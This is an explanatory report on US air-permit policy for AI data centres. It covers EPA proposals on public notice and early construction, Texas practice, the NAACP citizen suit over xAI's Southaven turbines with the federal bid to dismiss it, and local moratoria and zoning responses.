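Ohio's wording leaves room for cuts to public notice, since its regulator liked the option to "tailor the process" for minor permits, general permits and permits by rule. South Carolina's position is notable because its regulator added a formaldehyde test in response to comments on the gas generators in Spartanburg.

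Some states may have less choice over public notice than the EPA suggests. Many states have laws that forbid their agencies to be stricter than federal rules, according to the Environmental Protection Network. Once the federal minimum disappears, industry in those states could argue that the agency has to drop notice too.

#### Texas

The proposal matters a lot in Texas, where at least 38 data centres have received minor permits for on-site power since 2024. Those permits cover more than 2,100 diesel generators, according to reporting by the news outlet Floodlight cited in The Texas Tribune. One of the data centres, a Vantage site near San Antonio, may emit 99.8 tons of NOx a year. More than 100 people registered to speak at the EPA's online hearing on 22 July, and Public Citizen says nearly half came from Texas or talked about its regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

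Texas may already offer less public review than the federal rule requires. Earthjustice has accused the state of letting synthetic minor sources add equipment under permits by rule that give the public no meaningful say. If that is right, the EPA's proposal would weaken the legal case against this practice.

Texas has recently been under pressure to involve the public more. A state review called the members of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality "reluctant" regulators, and in 2023 the legislature ordered them to improve public participation. The commission adopted the resulting rules in January 2026 and said it planned to send parts of them to the EPA as a change to the state plan. Cyrus Reed of the Sierra Club's Texas chapter told the Tribune that Texas "generally doesn't go above federal requirements".

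If the commission decided to cut notice, it would first have to hold its own rulemaking and take public comment. Its last rulemaking gives opponents little reason for optimism. Public Citizen says the commission rejected more than 50 comments from community and environmental advocates, then changed its draft in response to more than 30 from business groups.

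## How much can be built before the air permit is issued?

A developer that needs a major permit may clear and level the land while it waits, but it may not install turbines or lay foundations for them. Since September 2025 the EPA has accepted that a developer may also put up an empty building shell. A rule the agency proposed in May 2026 would allow almost everything except the polluting equipment and the parts made specially for it. The rule was still not final in early December 2026.

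Outside tribal land, the federal ban on early building applies only to major sources. State rules determine what owners of minor sources may build early, and one industry group told the EPA that many states already allow some early building. Since most data centres get minor permits, the proposal matters most for large gas plants, such as the one xAI plans in Southaven with 41 permanent turbines.

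### The ban and the reason for it

In 1977 Congress barred anyone from constructing a major source without a permit, but it didn't define when construction begins. The EPA did so in a December 1978 memo. Under the memo, before getting a permit, a developer could plan, order equipment, clear and grade the site, and store equipment there. It could not do permanent work, which included installing building supports and foundations, paving, laying underground pipework and building permanent storage structures.

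The EPA put this policy into its regulations in 1980. Its 2026 proposal, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, describes what followed. The 1980 definition bars permanent physical work "on an emissions unit", meaning any part of a site that could emit a regulated pollutant. A 1986 memo extended this to anything needed to accommodate the unit. If a project would not serve its purpose without the polluting equipment, the owner had to wait for the permit before building any part of the project. On that reading, work could not start on the server halls of a data centre that can't run without its own turbines.

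The EPA applied the ban strictly. In 1993 it concluded that Georgia-Pacific needed a permit before digging a 40-foot pit and building a retaining wall at a plant in West Virginia. In 1995 it refused to let Minnesota make an exception for builders who wanted to pour footings before winter.

The EPA restricted construction before a permit was issued because money already spent on a project could make its permit harder to deny. In October 1978 an EPA official wrote that it is "extremely difficult to deny" a permit if a finished part of the project would then stand idle. He preferred stopping construction early to having a "white elephant" later. By 1996 the EPA was calling this the "equity in the ground" problem.

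### The letter of September 2025

The EPA drafted guidance in 2020 that dropped the 1986 reading, but never finished it. The idea came up again when TSMC asked to build the core and shell of a chip factory in Maricopa County, Arizona, before getting its air permit.

On 2 September 2025 Aaron Szabo, the EPA's assistant administrator for air, told the county in a letter that it could interpret its own rules to allow this, provided the work did not include any emissions unit, or any underground piping, supports or foundations that were part of one. The EPA announced the new interpretation nationally, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond told clients in *EPA Clarifies its Interpretation of What Constitutes “Begin Actual Construction”* that they could now install things such as cement pads before receiving a permit.

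The regulation did not change. Szabo's letter left the decision to the county, so another air agency could presumably keep to the stricter reading.

### What the proposed rule would allow

The proposal, published on 13 May 2026, would make the need for a permit depend on whether what is being built will pollute, rather than on whether the work is permanent. A developer would need a permit before starting physical work on "pollutant-emitting activities", a term the regulations already use but don't define. The proposal would define it to include any equipment or component that emits or could emit a regulated pollutant.

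The EPA's exclusions include offices, utility connections, and concrete pads, foundations, walls and roofs. The structural items qualify only if they have no piping, ductwork, wiring or anchor bolts "specifically and uniquely configured" for polluting equipment. The reasoning is that a plain slab or shell could also be used for a shop or warehouse.

Suppose a developer plans two server halls, a large gas turbine plant and forty diesel generators in a county with clean air, and the site is a major source. This is roughly what it could do before getting the permit:

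| Work | 1986 reading | September 2025 letter | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and level the land | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Put up the shells of the server halls | No, if the halls depend on the turbines | Yes | Yes |
| Pour plain concrete pads | No, if they are for generators | Unclear | Probably |
| Pour pads with anchor bolts placed for generators | No | No | No |
| Lay a gas line from the site boundary to the turbines | No | Probably not | Probably not |
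| Install diesel tanks | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Store turbines on the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install turbines or generators | No | No | No |

The pads are the hardest to classify. A single flat slab could hold a generator or a parked lorry, so the developer could pour it before the permit is issued. But the EPA would also require a permit before a developer arranges ordinary components in a way that serves only to support a polluting source. Forty identical slabs in a row beside a server hall might meet that description. The EPA wants the test to depend on what is visible on the site, not on the owner's intent, and it leaves doubtful cases to state and local agencies.

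The exclusion for utility connections names electricity, water, wastewater and telecommunications, but not gas. A gas pipe that also supplied heating for the offices might qualify, but one that fed only the turbines probably would not, because it would serve just the polluting equipment. Diesel tanks probably aren't excluded, because the storage exclusion covers only materials that give off no vapours or particles.

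### The developers' case

EPA (2026) presented the change as a way to support AI infrastructure and power generation and to cut "unnecessary permitting red tape". Industry groups have asked for it since the 1990s. BP told the EPA in 2017 that companies would risk money on foundations and electrical work to avoid losing a construction season, which matters most where the ground freezes.

Major permits can take the full year that the Act allows, plus the time needed to prepare the application, but states often aim to be faster. Georgia quotes six months or more for a major permit in a clean-air area, Indiana 270 days and Alabama 120 days, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026). Mississippi took less than seven months to permit xAI's permanent plant.

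Even a six-month wait is expensive for an AI company because a large site can earn so much revenue in a month. A developer that could build its server halls during the review might save much of that time, unless it is also waiting for turbines or a grid connection.

The EPA also argues that the present definition has led to inconsistent interpretations. It offers little evidence from the states beyond industry complaints, but the EPA itself took opposite positions on a building shell in its 1986 memo and 2025 letter. The Natural Resources Defense Council replies that the new test would cause more disputes, because agencies would have to classify turbine buildings, control rooms and switchyards one by one. The generator pads suggest that this is at least partly right. The proposal would settle how server halls are treated, but it would raise new questions about the equipment around them.

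The change could also make minor permits less attractive. If developers could build most of the site while waiting for a major permit, some who now accept emission caps to avoid the wait might choose the major permit and emit more.

### Who bears the risk of building early?

In 1978, the EPA raised the concern that money a developer had already spent on construction could influence the permit decision. It now answers that the developer spends that money at its own risk. If regulators refuse the permit or require different equipment, the developer loses its investment or pays to rebuild. The EPA also says that regulators lacked experience in 1978 and now have nearly 50 years of it.

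The Natural Resources Defense Council points out that this experience is poor evidence because regulators gained it while the ban was in force. Few of them have had to rule on a major project that had already been legally half built.

State and local regulators disagree about the danger of letting construction start before the permit is issued. Several supported the EPA's view in 2020. The National Association of Clean Air Agencies, which represents 156 agencies, did not, and told the EPA that equity in the ground "remains a serious concern". It said owners become less willing to change a design once they have started building, and can put legal or political pressure on the permitting agency. It was particularly worried about projects that receive public money. Minnesota's regulator said the promise of jobs would have the same effect.

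#### How early building can change the sums

Even an agency that ignored all pressure could reach a different result, because cost is part of the test for the best available controls. The agency divides the yearly cost of a control by the tons of pollution it removes each year, then compares that cost per ton with the cost at similar plants.

In a hypothetical case, a catalyst would cost $2 million a year and remove 400 tons of NOx a year, or $5,000 a ton. If the developer has already built without leaving room for it, and moving walls and pipes adds the equivalent of $1.2 million a year, the cost rises to $8,000 a ton. The agency might then decide that the catalyst is too expensive and accept a weaker control.

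The EPA says agencies must leave such rebuilding costs out, and it asked for comments on whether to write that into the rule. This would help, but the Natural Resources Defense Council doubts it would be enough, because the applicant supplies the cost figures and the agency may not be able to tell which costs come from rebuilding. A developer could also plan the early work so that the stricter control no longer fits.

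A finished layout can leave no room for pollution control equipment. According to the same comments, the Synthomer chemical plant in Pennsylvania had no space to connect several processes to a shared control device, so those processes went without effective controls. The plant was already operating, so this example doesn't show what happens during a permit review.

The proposal would apparently let a data centre developer install servers before the agency had considered whether a more efficient design would need fewer turbines. An agency might not consider this anyway, since regulators are generally reluctant to redesign a project around a different purpose.

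#### Is there evidence from actual permits?

No one seems to have counted how often agencies have refused or tightened permits after building began. The critics rely on regulators' experience and on psychological research finding that people are more likely to continue with something once they have put money into it.

Reviews change what gets built. In 2000 a federal appeals board sent back a permit for a Steel Dynamics plant because Indiana had not properly considered a catalyst for its furnace. If the company had already finished the building around the furnace, the board would have had the same legal duty, but the company would have had a stronger argument about cost.

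The data-centre disputes are consistent with the critics' fears but do not prove them, because nobody can say what the agencies would have decided if the sites had been empty. xAI ran turbines in Memphis and Southaven before it had permits, and in both places it later got permits for some of the same turbines or for others. Georgia, however, ordered VoltaGrid to stop installing engines in Covington and had not issued the company's permit by 31 August 2026.

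The Natural Resources Defense Council also argues that the proposal is either useless or harmful. If early building had no influence on permits, companies would build early only when they were already sure of getting one, and would gain little. If they gain a lot, it must be because the agency feels bound to approve. This argument is too simple for AI data centres, because a company that is 95% sure of its permit could sensibly risk the cost of a building shell to open months earlier, without expecting to influence the agency. But the high value of those months would also make it harder for a state to order the company to start again.

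The pressure probably affects the terms of a permit, such as whether it requires a catalyst or a lower emissions limit, more than whether the permit is refused. It would also affect the public's part in the decision, since residents could be commenting on a draft permit while the server halls were going up next door.

### Does the Clean Air Act allow it?

The EPA says this proposal, like its one on public notice, follows the best reading of the law. The Act requires a permit to construct a "source" of air pollution. The EPA reasons that something that does not pollute is not a source, and that nothing in the Act forbids a company from spending money before it has a permit.

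The critics reply that the Act bans construction of a "major emitting facility" and lists whole plants, such as oil refineries and steel mills, as examples. Their best argument comes from the rules for nonattainment areas, where the agency can't issue a permit without an analysis of alternative sites, sizes and production processes showing that the project's benefits significantly outweigh the costs of its location and construction. Comparing sites makes little sense after the developer has built half the project on one of them. The public hearing on alternatives in clean-air areas supports the same argument, though less strongly.

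The eleven groups also argue that the present rules are too loose, because they let a developer clear a forest before anyone has reviewed the site. A court could reject this argument and still find the proposal unlawful.

### Faster operating permits

Szabo's May 2026 memo lets EPA staff finish reviewing a Title V operating permit before their 45 days are up. This usually does not affect when construction can start, because most new sources apply for that permit only after they begin operating. It could save up to about six weeks where a state handles the construction and operating permits together, or where an existing major site needs a revised permit before it can use new equipment.

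### Where the proposal stands

Comments on the proposed construction rule closed on 29 June 2026. The eleven groups asked the EPA to withdraw it. Jones (2026) reported in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* on 15 October that some of the year's EPA permitting changes were still proposals. No final version of the construction rule seems to have appeared by early December. Until one appears, the 1980 definition remains in force, along with the EPA's looser interpretation of it.

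A final rule would apply at once where the EPA issues the permits, and in most places where a state issues them under EPA regulations. States with their own approved plans would have to amend them first, and existing regulations allow up to three years for such changes. The EPA has asked whether it should require states to adopt the new definition. States may always set stricter rules, so a developer could still be allowed to pour a concrete pad before getting a permit in one state but not in another.

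## Who enforces the rules when regulators do not act?

If neither an air agency nor the EPA acts against a polluter, the Clean Air Act lets private parties sue the polluter through a citizen suit. The NAACP brought one over xAI's unpermitted turbines in Southaven. In June 2026 the Justice Department tried to end the case, arguing that when the federal government decides not to enforce the Act, nobody else may do so over its objection. In October a federal judge refused to end the case, and the appeals court had not ruled on the question by late November.

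### The three enforcers

The state or county air agency usually acts first, because it issued the permit or should have. Georgia, for example, ordered VoltaGrid to stop installing gas engines in Covington. But an agency is unlikely to pursue a company for following the agency's own advice, and Mississippi's regulator had told xAI in writing that it needed no permit.

The EPA can act when a state does not, and a state's approval does not bind the EPA. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) lists the agency's powers and cites a 2004 Supreme Court decision that the EPA may block a new plant even after the state has permitted it.

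| Enforcer | What it can do | What can hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| State or county air agency | Enforce the state plan and its own permits | Its own earlier decisions, staff, state politics |
| EPA | Order a company to comply, impose a penalty, sue, or stop construction of a major source | Staff and the administration's priorities |
| Private parties | Sue the polluter, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the Act requires | Cost, proof, and a government lawsuit over the same breach |

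Private plaintiffs who say a company is breaking an emission limit must notify the EPA, the state and the company 60 days before they sue. If the EPA or the state then brings its own case and pursues it diligently, the private suit can't go ahead. A notice can therefore lead to government enforcement without a private suit. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* describes a 2025 notice over plastic pollution near Seadrift, Texas, under the Clean Water Act, which has similar rules. The state opened an investigation and sued the company before Earthjustice's client could.

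In Southaven, the NAACP gave xAI notice on 13 February 2026 that it intended to sue, and it sued on 14 April, 60 days later, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). xAI added turbines between the notice and the suit.

### What a citizen suit can win

A successful plaintiff gets no damages. The court can order the company to comply and can impose civil penalties, which go to the US Treasury, though the court may direct up to $100,000 to a project that benefits health or the environment. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines and make xAI install the best available controls, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

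It also wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting from 1 August 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to the day of the lawsuit would cost at most about $32 million. That is a small sum for an AI company. By Thomas's estimate of revenue per megawatt, the 495 megawatts of turbines named in the complaint could support $14–16 million of revenue a day. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, and judges often impose less.

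A company in a hurry could treat such penalties as a cost of opening early. An order to switch off the turbines would be much harder to absorb, so the injunction matters more than the fine.

### The EPA since January 2025

The EPA now has fewer people to do its share of this work. In July 2025 it announced that its workforce would fall 23%, from 16,155 that January to 12,448. It was also closing its Office of Research and Development, which produced much of the science behind the national air quality standards.

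Congress did not force these cuts. The White House asked it to cut the EPA's 2026 budget by more than half, to about $4.2 billion, but Congress approved about $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before.

The EPA says it is becoming more efficient. It said the reorganisation would save $748.8 million and help it carry out its core mission, and it created a new science office closer to the staff who write rules. Its enforcement office now describes its approach as "compliance first", which means helping companies return to compliance quickly before turning to penalties. This can be sensible for a company that missed a test or filed a report late. It is less convincing for a company that builds a power plant without a permit, because the company earns money from the plant every day the discussion continues.

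Two policy memos matter more for data centres than the number of staff. In March 2025 the enforcement office told its staff that their actions must not shut down energy production or power generation unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health or the law expressly required it. An on-site turbine plant generates power, so the policy discourages the order that the NAACP is asking for. Under a December 2025 memo, which the Justice Department quotes in the xAI case, enforcement "must properly consider Executive Orders", including those promoting energy production and AI.

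#### What the case counts show

The Environmental Integrity Project found that the Justice Department filed 16 civil cases referred by the EPA in the 12 months after the January 2025 inauguration. That was 76% fewer than in President Biden's first year, which implies about 67 cases then.

The fall is too large to be chance, and companies are unlikely to have become so much more law-abiding in a year. But the figure leaves out most of what the EPA does, because the agency settles most of its cases itself, out of court, with an order or a penalty. It also counts a refinery that poisoned a neighbourhood the same as a small breach. Inspection counts have a similar weakness, since a brief visit and a week of stack tests each count as one. State staff also do most of the inspecting.

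None of these totals measures how well data centres comply. The EPA did little routine checking of minor permits even before 2025, so it was never very likely to notice a faulty 99-ton cap, and the staff cuts have made that less likely.

In Southaven, the NAACP notified the EPA of the alleged violations, and the government responded by sending lawyers to court to stop the case. A shortage of staff therefore does not explain why regulators did not act there.

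### The Justice Department steps in

On 6 May the NAACP asked Judge Debra Brown for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed permanently. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* says that the federal government had never entered a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss it.

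The department's method was also unusual, because it asked to join the case as a plaintiff alongside the NAACP. Under federal court rules, a plaintiff may drop its own case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment, and xAI had done neither. The department argued that once it was a plaintiff, it could use this rule to drop the whole case, including the NAACP's claims.

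The Justice Department made an early mistake in its motion to join the NAACP's suit against xAI. The NAACP pointed out that the Clean Air Act gives the right to join a citizen suit to the EPA's administrator, not to the department or the administration in general. In July the department said that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

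#### The national security claim

The motion relied on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, chief AI officer of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Stanley wrote that keeping xAI's Grok model available was "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok had helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. He also said many of the department's tools would suffer if limits on energy or spare computing capacity prevented it from using and upgrading Grok.

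The declaration shows that the military uses Grok, but it is weaker evidence that the military needs these particular turbines. Stanley described Grok as one of four advanced commercial models that can support national security work and one of three suited to critical operations on classified networks, so the department had alternatives. Stanley also said that Grok has features no other leading model offers, but the motion does not identify them.

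Mississippi supported the federal government. It said that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy".

The Justice Department argued that the court could not weigh any of this because the judge had no role once the government decided to drop the case, whatever its reasons. The argument did not depend on xAI having obeyed the law. The department said the government had discretion to decide that a violation, "assuming any occurred", should not lead to a lawsuit.

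#### The argument from the Act

The department first argued that Congress made the government the main enforcer and gave citizens a supporting role. It pointed to the 60-day notice, the government's right to join any citizen suit, and the rule that a government case displaces a private one. In *Gwaltney*, a 1987 water pollution case, the Supreme Court said that citizen suits are meant to "supplement rather than to supplant" government action. The Court worried about a private party seeking penalties that the EPA had agreed to give up in exchange for compliance.

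In most of the department's examples, the government had enforced the law in some way and the citizens wanted more. In *Gwaltney*'s example the EPA had ordered the polluter to comply. In another case it had brought a city into compliance, and in others it had sued or settled. In the xAI case in Southaven, the federal government had done nothing to enforce the law. The state's order to retire the turbines came after the motion and was not a lawsuit of the kind that displaces a citizen suit.

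The Clean Air Act also gives the government no power to dismiss private suits. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue companies that defraud the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss those suits over the objections of the people who brought them. The Justice Department cites this power as a reason those suits are constitutional. But the provision also suggests that Congress knows how to write such a power and left it out of the Clean Air Act. The EPA itself uses the same kind of reasoning in its public notice proposal.

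#### The argument from presidential power

The second argument is about the Constitution and could have much wider effects. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The department reasons in roughly these steps:

1. Punishing lawbreakers with fines paid to the Treasury is an executive power.
2. Executive power includes deciding that a particular violation is not worth pursuing.
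3. A private group that seeks those fines over the government's objection takes that decision away from the president.
4. Courts should avoid reading a law in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts, so they should read the Act as letting the government dismiss.

The Act already gives the government one way to stop a citizen suit, by bringing its own case. The department said this made the problem worse, because the president would have to prosecute somebody to stop a private party from doing so.

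It accepted that people can sue under civil rights or competition law, because they seek compensation for their own losses. A Clean Air Act plaintiff collects nothing, and the penalties go to the public.

That distinction applies better to the fines than to the injunction. Someone who lives beside a power plant and wants it to stop polluting is seeking a personal remedy, like a neighbour who sues over smoke or noise. The department answered that the claim for penalties alone allowed it to dismiss the whole case. But if the constitutional problem concerns only the penalties, a court could remove that claim and let the rest of the case continue.

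### The judge's answers

On 19 October, Judge Brown ruled on the government's motion, allowing the EPA's administrator to join the case but holding that this did not give the administrator the right to end it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen suit on its own, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). This matters because courts may choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only if the law's wording allows it.

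The judge also wrote that the EPA's role as a primary enforcer does not give the government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". She said Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the Act (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

The history of the law supports that reading, although a 1970 Senate report quoted by the Justice Department said that courts might sometimes dismiss a citizen suit after looking at what the agency had done. Even then, a judge would make the decision after considering the facts, whereas the department wanted a dismissal that no judge could review.

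On 30 October the judge ruled on xAI's own motion. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources and rejected xAI's claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional. She reasoned that people who bring these suits sue in their own name and on their own behalf, and seek penalties that help remedy harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power", according to Stan. She also rejected an argument based on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties.

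Her answer depends on treating a fine paid to the Treasury as a remedy for the plaintiff. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* in 2000, because the threat of a fine deters the company from polluting the plaintiff's surroundings again. District judges must follow that decision. The Justice Department acknowledged this and said it would argue in a higher court that *Laidlaw* was wrong.

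### Where the case stands

The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, on 18 September, while its motion was still undecided, claiming that the delay amounted to a refusal. Bot Mutiny reported that xAI told the appeals court the military relies on Grok to choose targets. The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case because Judge Brown had not yet ruled, and the judge later called the appeal premature.

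The Fifth Circuit's refusal was based on timing, so it gives little indication of how the court would decide the main issue. The judge gave the government until 23 October to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part in the case.

The court postponed its August hearing on the injunction, and by late November there was no sign that it had decided the matter or that the Fifth Circuit had ruled on either October order. The latest development on Earthjustice's case page was the 30 October ruling. A company that loses a motion to dismiss usually cannot appeal until the case ends, although courts make exceptions, and the government may argue that it needs an answer sooner.

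National security could matter more at the injunction stage than it has so far. Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge must consider the public interest, and may hesitate to switch off computers that the military says it uses. The judge could instead order xAI to add controls or cut its use of the dirtiest turbines. Delay also helps xAI because it has to retire the last of the temporary turbines by 14 July 2027 anyway, after which the dispute would mostly be about penalties.

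### If a higher court disagreed

The federal government has a reasonable chance on appeal in the xAI case. In 2024 the full Fifth Circuit considered another citizen suit under the Clean Air Act, against ExxonMobil. The plaintiffs won, but Judge Edith Jones, joined by seven colleagues, warned in dissent that such suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Judge Davis and six others saw no constitutional problem, but one of their three reasons was that the federal government supported the suit, whereas it opposes the xAI suit.

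The Supreme Court might also be receptive to arguments against citizen suits. In *Laidlaw*, Justice Kennedy wrote that such suits raised "difficult and fundamental questions" about executive power, and Justice Scalia objected in dissent that they turned a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA". The legal scholar Richard Lazarus told Fortune (2026) that the Court is now "more like Scalia's court" than when Scalia sat on it.

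A higher court could side with the government in several ways, with very different results for other data centres.

The narrowest option would be to accept that the Clean Air Act lets the government dismiss a citizen suit. Neighbours could still sue, but the administration could end any case it disliked. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* warned that this would be a powerful new tool and might extend to other laws. It would most help developers with political allies in Washington. The government would have to step in publicly in each case it wanted to end. The court rule it relied on in Southaven works only early in a lawsuit, so a developer hoping for federal help would have a reason to delay filing its answer.

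If the court struck down only the penalties, plaintiffs could still ask for an injunction. But developers would risk less by building first, because a company that got its permit or removed its turbines before judgment might pay nothing.

The broadest ruling would bar private parties from enforcing the Act against polluters. Nearly every major federal environmental law has a citizen-suit provision, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so the ruling would also affect enforcement of water pollution and hazardous waste laws.

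Without citizen suits, neighbours could still appeal against permits in state courts or petition the EPA over a Title V permit, but both require a permit to challenge. xAI's temporary turbines had none, so a citizen suit was the main legal route to a court. Neighbours also use citizen suits to enforce permits once a plant is running. If a data centre with a 99-ton cap emitted 150 tons and its regulator did nothing, neighbours without the right to sue could do little about it under federal law, even if they learned of the breach from twice-yearly emission figures like those commenters won in Spartanburg.

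A Fifth Circuit decision would bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Texas matters most because many data centres there have minor permits for on-site power. Virginia, Georgia and the Carolinas are in other circuits, where only the Supreme Court could settle the question.

If Judge Brown's rulings stand, developers will bear the risk of relying on a state agency's approval. Greenberg Traurig notes that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private parties can sue a company even when a state agency has approved its actions. A letter like the one xAI got from Mississippi would then give a developer or its lenders much less protection, and waiting for a permit would look like the safer choice.

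Even a government victory would not protect a company permanently. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek civil penalties. A new administration taking office in January 2029 could therefore still sue over turbines that ran without permits in 2025, unless the courts had dismissed the case in a way that barred a new suit. The Justice Department asked for that kind of dismissal in Southaven.

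## Does weaker federal review shift oversight to local bodies?

Weaker federal review shifts only a little oversight to local bodies. The EPA's changes give state air agencies more discretion and remove some requirements without transferring them to another body. Cities and counties gain almost no legal power from the changes.

Local governments have still become very active regulators of data centres. Hunter (2026), in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*, reports that more than 300 local moratoria (temporary halts on approving new projects) were in force across 45 states in early November 2026. The figure comes from the DIGS Lab at the University of Virginia, which collects data-centre policies.

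The timing suggests that federal air policy did not cause this wave. The lab recorded 73 new moratoria in June 2026, the month before the EPA proposed to end mandatory public notice for minor permits, then 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The EPA has not finalized that rule, so no state has yet changed its practice because of it.

In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. They most often objected to the use of water and energy. Fewer cited pollution, and those who did mostly meant noise.

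Weaker review could still send more people to local bodies later. If a state stops announcing minor air permits, the zoning hearing may be the only meeting where a neighbour can speak before construction starts.

### Who gains a choice from the EPA's changes?

Most of the federal changes transfer no power to another public body, but people who say that oversight is moving to local bodies tend to treat all of them as one transfer.

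| Federal change | Who gains the choice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice for minor permits | State and local air agencies | Proposed, not final |
| Building before a major permit | Developers, with air agencies deciding doubtful cases | Proposed, though the EPA has read the old rule more loosely since September 2025 |
| Paid running of emergency generators | Utilities and generator owners | Guidance since May 2025, not binding |
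| Acid Rain Program at off-grid plants | Developers | Guidance since July 2026 |
| Fewer federal enforcement cases | Nobody by law, though states and private plaintiffs can act | Continuing |

Even the public notice proposal would pass the decision to air agencies, and most counties do not run one. The National Association of Clean Air Agencies has 156 state and local members, while the country has more than 3,000 counties.

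Counties that run their own air agencies have not always regulated more strictly. Shelby County accepted xAI's argument that its trailer-mounted turbines in Memphis needed no permit. Maricopa County gained the power to decide whether construction could start before a permit was issued, but only because a chip maker had asked for it.

EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said in June that such matters were for states and local communities, but this left communities only the power over land use that they already had.

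### The argument over state leadership

The EPA argues that states know their own industries and that the Clean Air Act put them in charge of most permitting from the start. EPA spokesperson Carolyn Holran told the Associated Press that each state would choose its own process for permitting minor sources.

Critics expect protection to depend more on where people live. Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality office, told the Associated Press that the plan could create "an unlevel playing field". People in one state could know nothing about a new data centre's emissions while a neighbouring state monitored emissions from its own.

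Koerber makes a good point, but letting states decide produces some unevenness, and the EPA would call that a benefit. Exhaust that crosses state lines is a harder problem. For example, most of the estimated deaths from xAI's turbines in Southaven would occur outside Mississippi, whose regulator let the turbines run. A state that gets the investment while most of the pollution goes elsewhere has little reason to be strict, however well it knows local conditions.

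#### Do states compete by lowering standards?

Much of this stems from the fear of a "race to the bottom", in which states weaken their rules to attract business and others follow. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers who face restrictions in one state may move to a neighbouring state with weaker protections.

Virginia, Texas and Arizona competed for data centres with generous tax exemptions and faster permits, according to *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* (Bridges, 2026), a review of more than 700 policies by the head of the University of Virginia project. States seem to have competed more on taxes and speed, such as Ohio's 45-day approval for on-site power plants, than on how much a generator may emit.

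Older research on pollution control gives limited support to the theory of a race to the bottom, in which states follow their rivals in loosening enforcement but not in tightening it. In 2007, the political scientist David Konisky reported that states' enforcement of federal pollution laws did respond to what their economic rivals were doing, but not in this lopsided way. His study came long before the rush for AI computing, and few factories were worth as much to a state as a large data centre may be now.

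Bridges found that policy turned sharply in 2025 and 2026, with many jurisdictions repealing or tightening their tax exemptions for data centres. In *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a Rockefeller Institute of Government brief, Scott (2026) reports that Iowa now limits its sales tax exemption for new data centres to 10 or 15 years and that Minnesota has ended its exemption on electricity. Kansas, by contrast, started an exemption in July 2025.

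Towns also copy each other's restrictions. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives two examples. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused data centres for six months because developers had approached its neighbours. Officials in both places seem to have feared that a project turned away next door would come to them.

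### What a city or county can do

Land-use law is the main local tool. Many places used to allow data centres "by right", meaning a project that met its zone's ordinary rules got approval without a vote. Some counties, including Loudoun and Fairfax in Virginia and others in North Carolina and Michigan, now require a special permit. The developer has to submit studies, the public gets a hearing, and elected officials may refuse the permit. Warrenton, Virginia, and Big Rapids Township, Michigan, went further and took data centres off their lists of permitted uses.

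A local board that can refuse a data centre can also set conditions for approving it. Bridges found that many local ordinances now require noise studies, air quality monitoring, and a minimum distance from schools and homes.

The distance rule may protect health more than it appears to. An air agency mostly accepts the developer's choice of site and checks the emissions. The harm from those emissions depends heavily on how many people live downwind, and a county board can steer a gas plant to a less populated area. It can also push the plant to the edge of the county, where the exhaust affects people in the neighbouring county.

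Air sensors are a weaker tool. The state has sensors in Loudoun's Data Center Alley, but regulators have not worked out how much of the pollution there comes from data centres. A county with a few sensors of its own would have the same difficulty. It might learn more by requiring operators to report when their generators run, if state law allows it. Virginia's legislators considered a similar statewide rule in 2026 but dropped it.

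Counties can also advise the state. In March 2026 an advisory council chaired by Zaragoza urged Fairfax County to ask Virginia's regulator for several things:

- the flexibility to require the best available controls on any project with diesel generators, and not only at data centres;
- Tier 4 engines wherever an owner replaces a Tier 2 one;
- encouragement for batteries that can cover outages lasting hours;
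- more attention to fuel cells, which the council said cost more to buy but less over their lifetime.

The advice probably changed little, because the regulator was already moving to Tier 4 for new data-centre generators.

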